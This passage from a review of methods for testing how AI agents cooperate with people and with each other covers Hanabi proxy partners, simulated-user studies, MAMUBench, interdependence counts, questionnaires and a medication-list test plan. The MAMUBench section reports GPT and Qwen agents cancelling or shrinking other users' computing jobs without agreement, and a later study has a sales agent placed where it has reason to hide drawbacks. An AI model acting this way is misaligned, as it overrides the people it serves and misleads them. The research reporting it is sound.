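| **Clone refined by self-play** | 12.76 | 15 | 14.03 |
| **Self-play** | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 |
| **DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions** | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 5.43 | 0 | 14.38 |
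| **Clone of the released games** | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 |
| **The proxies themselves** | 22.76 | 23 | 20.86 |

The best two-player agent used no human data. The agent trained to imitate the released games scored worst, even though it predicted human moves better than any other agent the organisers entered, so an agent can predict people well and still play badly with them. DeepSeek-R1 is a language model from early 2025 and played only 100 games, so its scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

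The medians matter when failure has serious consequences. Other-Play's median score was 19 points, but its average was only 13.91 because so many games failed badly. A designer who saw only the average might mistake Other-Play for a mediocre but steady partner.

A proxy is better for ranking agents than for predicting their scores with people. Dizdarević and colleagues tested off-belief agents that Hu and colleagues had already trained. The level 4 agents had averaged 16.76 with Hu and colleagues' proxy, about four points less than with Dizdarević and colleagues' new proxies. The new proxies probably play better and rescue more games. Both tests ranked off-belief learning above Other-Play, and Other-Play above self-play. The new proxies represent experienced players from a single community. They respond to what happens during a game but don't learn a partner's habits from one game to the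 next.

### Simulated users

When the task involves conversation and shared files, designers can prompt language models to play the users. In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) had an AI agent and up to two simulated colleagues use data to answer 38 archaeological questions, such as in which century copper use first peaked. Over 1,482 sessions, they varied who was on the team and how it organised its work.

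The agent's answers scored an average of 0.71 out of 1 when it worked alone, 0.68 or 0.69 with one colleague, and 0.63 with two, although the larger teams exchanged more messages. In one session, a colleague asked for broader evidence, but the agent did not have to act on the request, and it gave the wrong century as its answer.

Kotalwar et al. then had each team write down who knew what and which actions needed a particular member's approval. With two colleagues, the score rose from 0.63 to 0.76. It was 0.69 with the written record alone and 0.64 with approvals assigned by the researchers. The standard errors were around 0.05, so only the rise from 0.63 to 0.76 stands out.

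One model, DeepSeek V3.2, played every participant. The "researcher" had instructions to attend to the meaning of the question but knew nothing that the agent didn't. The study can therefore show how a team fails to use what its members know, but it probably underestimates what a real archaeologist would add.

#### One agent for everyone or one agent each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) examines what happens when several people's agents have to share something. It compares a single agent that serves every user, called the coordinator, with a team in which each user has a separate agent and the agents can message each other. Three of the four environments make up MAMUBench, a benchmark with 74 scenarios, and the fourth is a queue of software changes waiting for release. The table gives results for three environments.

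| What the users share | Measure of success | Model | Separate agents | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **An overnight budget for AI computing** | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | Claude Opus 5 | 30% | 64% |
| | | Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 32% |
| **A queue of software changes** | Value of released changes, as a share of the best possible | Claude Opus 5 | 81% | 92% |
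| | | Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 93% |
| **A full clinic calendar** | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | Claude Opus 5 | 71% | 84% |
| | | Claude Sonnet 5 | 65% | 74% |

In the fourth environment, groups placed a joint food order or booked a trip, and one user made a special request. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The causes varied. With the computing budget, many agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16, and the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents fell from 82% to 25%. This resembles the "bystander effect" that a colleague of Team Agent described, but among AI agents.

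GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs 3.9 to 7.1 times per run without agreement, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs in the same scenario, so a designer who looked only at the group's total would favour behaviour that most users would object to.

Timing was often the problem in the group orders. The agent that placed the order had been sent the special request in at least 94% of cases, but the request was in the text the agent was working from in only 47–67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a software check that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. With the check, 73% of Opus 5's failed orders succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun without it. Better conventions about what to order would not have helped an agent that hadn't yet seen the request.

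Clearer instructions were enough in the clinic. The team told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. The success rate rose from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5.

These tests are cheaper than recruiting hundreds of users, but they are still expensive. Running each MAMUBench scenario once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The simulated users also can't ask each other what is going on, as friends ordering dinner would.

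Coordination can still fail when everyone shares the same agent. *μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents that each served several simulated people in a shared space. An agent succeeded if it met every person's goals without breaching anyone's privacy. Success became less common as groups grew, even for the more capable systems.

#### How far to trust simulated users

A comparison of simulated and real people gives reason for caution. In *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran 2,000 conversations between an AI agent and a simulated person, then had 290 real people take part in the same five scenarios. Two scenarios were job negotiations, and in the other three the agent had a reason to hide something. The researchers varied the agent's traits, including whether it showed its reasoning.

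In the simulated negotiations, the person's personality had the largest effect on the outcome. With real people, the agent's traits mattered more, especially whether it showed its reasoning. Simulation also got the direction of one effect on a language-model judge's ratings wrong. When a sales agent had a reason to hide a product's drawbacks, showing its reasoning lowered the judge's ratings of its truthfulness in simulation but raised them in the conversations with people. The people themselves found the agent less truthful when it showed its reasoning.

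The comparison is limited because the simulations used GPT-4o, which is far behind current models, and because the goals partly conflicted, unlike those of a team. Of the 290 people, 265 scored high on agreeableness, so that trait varied too little for its effect to be estimated well. The analysis estimated the strength of each effect but didn't test whether it was statistically significant. Still, the comparison's results fit with a replication of 156 psychology experiments that Cohen and colleagues cite, in which language models reproduced roughly three-quarters of the main effects but made them two to three times too large.

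Simulated users are more useful for finding technical faults, such as a message that arrives too late, than for predicting how people will feel or respond. Faults that turn up in simulation are worth fixing, but finding none is only weak evidence that the team will work well with real people.

### Tests with people

Testing a model by itself can't replace testing it with users. *ChatBench* compared two language models' accuracy on 396 questions with the accuracy of people who answered the same questions by talking to the models. Across 7,336 conversations, the models' own accuracy did not predict how well people did with their help. The leading methods for game-playing agents have also ranked differently in trials with people than in tests without them.

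#### Measuring who relies on whom

A team's score can hide how little its members cooperate. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, therefore count *interdependencies*, cases in which one partner's action makes a later action by the other possible. They describe each action by the facts it requires and the facts it makes true. If action b by one partner makes true what action a by the other requires, the two actions are interdependent:

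add(b) ⊆ pre(a).

For example, one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. The interdependence is *constructive* if the onion ends up in a finished soup and the cooks don't just pass it back and forth.

In the Counter Circuit kitchen, one cook can do the whole job alone. Biswas and colleagues paired agents with copies of themselves there and found that two methods, COLE and HSP, both scored 120. But the COLE pair averaged 10.23 constructive interdependencies, while the HSP pair averaged 1.82. The HSP cooks mostly worked independently, a difference the score did not measure.

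The final study with people had 31 participants. In Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make a soup alone, higher-scoring teams also cooperated more (a correlation of 0.81). In Counter Circuit, the correlation was only 0.19, and the agents missed 70% to 98% of the openings people gave them, depending on the method.

That figure probably overstates how often the agents ignored an offer. The measure treats any onion on the counter as an offer, but a person may have put it down to free their hands. A test with a script that always passes onions across the counter avoids this problem, because every onion it puts there is an offer. Fictitious Co-Play and HSP agents took none of the script's onions, and their teams delivered no soup.

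Biswas and colleagues show that a high score doesn't prove that a team cooperated, but whether the team needs more cooperation depends on the task. When a botched handover could hurt someone, an agent may be right to do the job alone, which is a safe action in the sense used earlier. The interdependence measure misses cooperation that involves no object, such as stepping aside in a corridor.

#### Asking people about the partnership

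*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* presents two questionnaires, tested on 409 people in three studies. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements about the partner, such as whether it made clear what it wanted to achieve. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements about the team as a whole, the partner's contribution and the person's own contribution. People rate each statement from 1 to 6. Versions about a human partner use the same wording, so designers can compare an agent with a colleague.

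The 94 people in the Hanabi study gave these average ratings.

| | Another person | Rule-based agent | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perceived cooperativity** | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| **Partner's contribution** | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| **Own contribution** | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The questionnaires clearly distinguish a good agent from a bad one. The small gap between the human partner and the rule-based agent is harder to interpret, because participants learned just before answering who their partner had been. Participants rated their own contribution about the same whoever their partner was. This may be because people think of themselves as cooperative, or because Hanabi gives them no choice but to cooperate.

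The researchers have not yet shown that higher ratings are linked to better performance or fewer errors. They recommend trying the questions on a small group first, then surveying people after every session, because they mix up their memories of different partners. Answers to single statements can also help identify a fault. For example, low marks for predictability call for a different fix from low marks for communication.

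### A test plan for one agent

A language-model agent might keep a shared task list for volunteers shopping for a community dinner, or for nurses giving medicines on a hospital ward. A tick next to an item means "done" in some teams and "I'm doing this" in others. If the agent wrongly takes a tick to mean "done", the volunteers could end up without rice, or a patient could miss a dose.

The agent can act on the tick or ask what it means. By the earlier rule for asking for help, acting is better when the chance of a misreading is below the time lost by asking divided by the time lost to a misreading. Suppose asking takes one minute. If the volunteers lose ten minutes to a forgotten item, the agent can act if it misreads fewer than 10% of ticks. If the hospital decides that a missed dose is at least as bad as 1,000 lost minutes, the limit is at most 0.1%.

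By the standard used for Cat and Dog, 29 correct readings in a row would be enough evidence to act on a tick at the dinner, but 2,995 would be needed on the ward. A test can therefore justify acting on a tick in the first case, but hardly in the second.

On the ward, the agent should instead write out the patient, medicine and time before it changes the list, and a nurse should repeat them back from the patient's chart. A record will then be wrong only if the agent misreads the tick and the nurse misses the mistake. If the agent misreads fewer than 1% of ticks and nurses miss fewer than 10% of mistakes, fewer than 0.1% of records will be wrong. Reading 299 ticks in a row correctly supports the first figure, and catching all of 29 planted mistakes supports the second. This takes 328 trials instead of 2,995, because testers plant mistakes instead of waiting for them to happen.

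| Step | Community dinner | Hospital ward | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine partners** | Agents from several companies share the list | The same, plus the pharmacy's software | Evidence: models often misread partners built on other models |
| **Simulated users** | 100 dinners with two to eight users | 1,000 shifts with late, missing and contradictory messages | Evidence that simulation finds such faults; the numbers are judgement |
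| **People** | 46 teams new to the agent | Nurses on a mock ward with invented patients, with and without the agent | Judgement, apart from the calculated number of teams |
| **Swapped conventions** | A tick means "done" in half the teams and "I'm doing this" in the rest | The same, and the meaning changes at one shift handover | Evidence that agents miss unfamiliar conventions; the handover is judgement |
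| **Injected misunderstandings** | The agent wrongly reports one item as bought | 29 wrong records among at least 299 genuine ones, some late in long shifts | Evidence that people miss more planted errors late in a session; the numbers follow from the chosen limits |
| **Measures** | Misread ticks, forgotten and duplicate items, openings the agent ignored, cooperativity ratings | Misread ticks, uncorrected records, time to correct them, needless questions, cooperativity ratings | Evidence that scores and ratings can disagree; the choice of measures is judgement |
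| **Stopping rule** | At the second misread tick, stop and make the agent ask every time | At the first misread tick or missed mistake, stop and find the cause | Judgement |

The dinner test uses 46 teams instead of 29 because it allows one misreading. Each team adds only one tick to the count, since ten ticks from one team are little evidence about the next. The same goes for the nurses, so 328 is a minimum, and the hospital should spread the trials over as many people as it can.

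The ward calculation also assumes that nurses catch real mistakes as readily as planted ones, but they may miss more of the real ones. One record in 11 would be wrong in the test, which gives nurses a reason to stay alert, while real mistakes should be much rarer. Telling nurses that the stakes are high is unlikely to keep them as alert when mistakes are rare, because the warnings in Johnson's experiment did not make people more accurate. A better check is to follow the main test with several long shifts that contain only one or two planted mistakes each.

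Passing would justify a trial on one ward, with staff keeping their usual medicine records alongside the agent's. If an update changes how the agent interprets ticks or phrases its records, the count of trials should restart, because the earlier trials didn't test the new behaviour.
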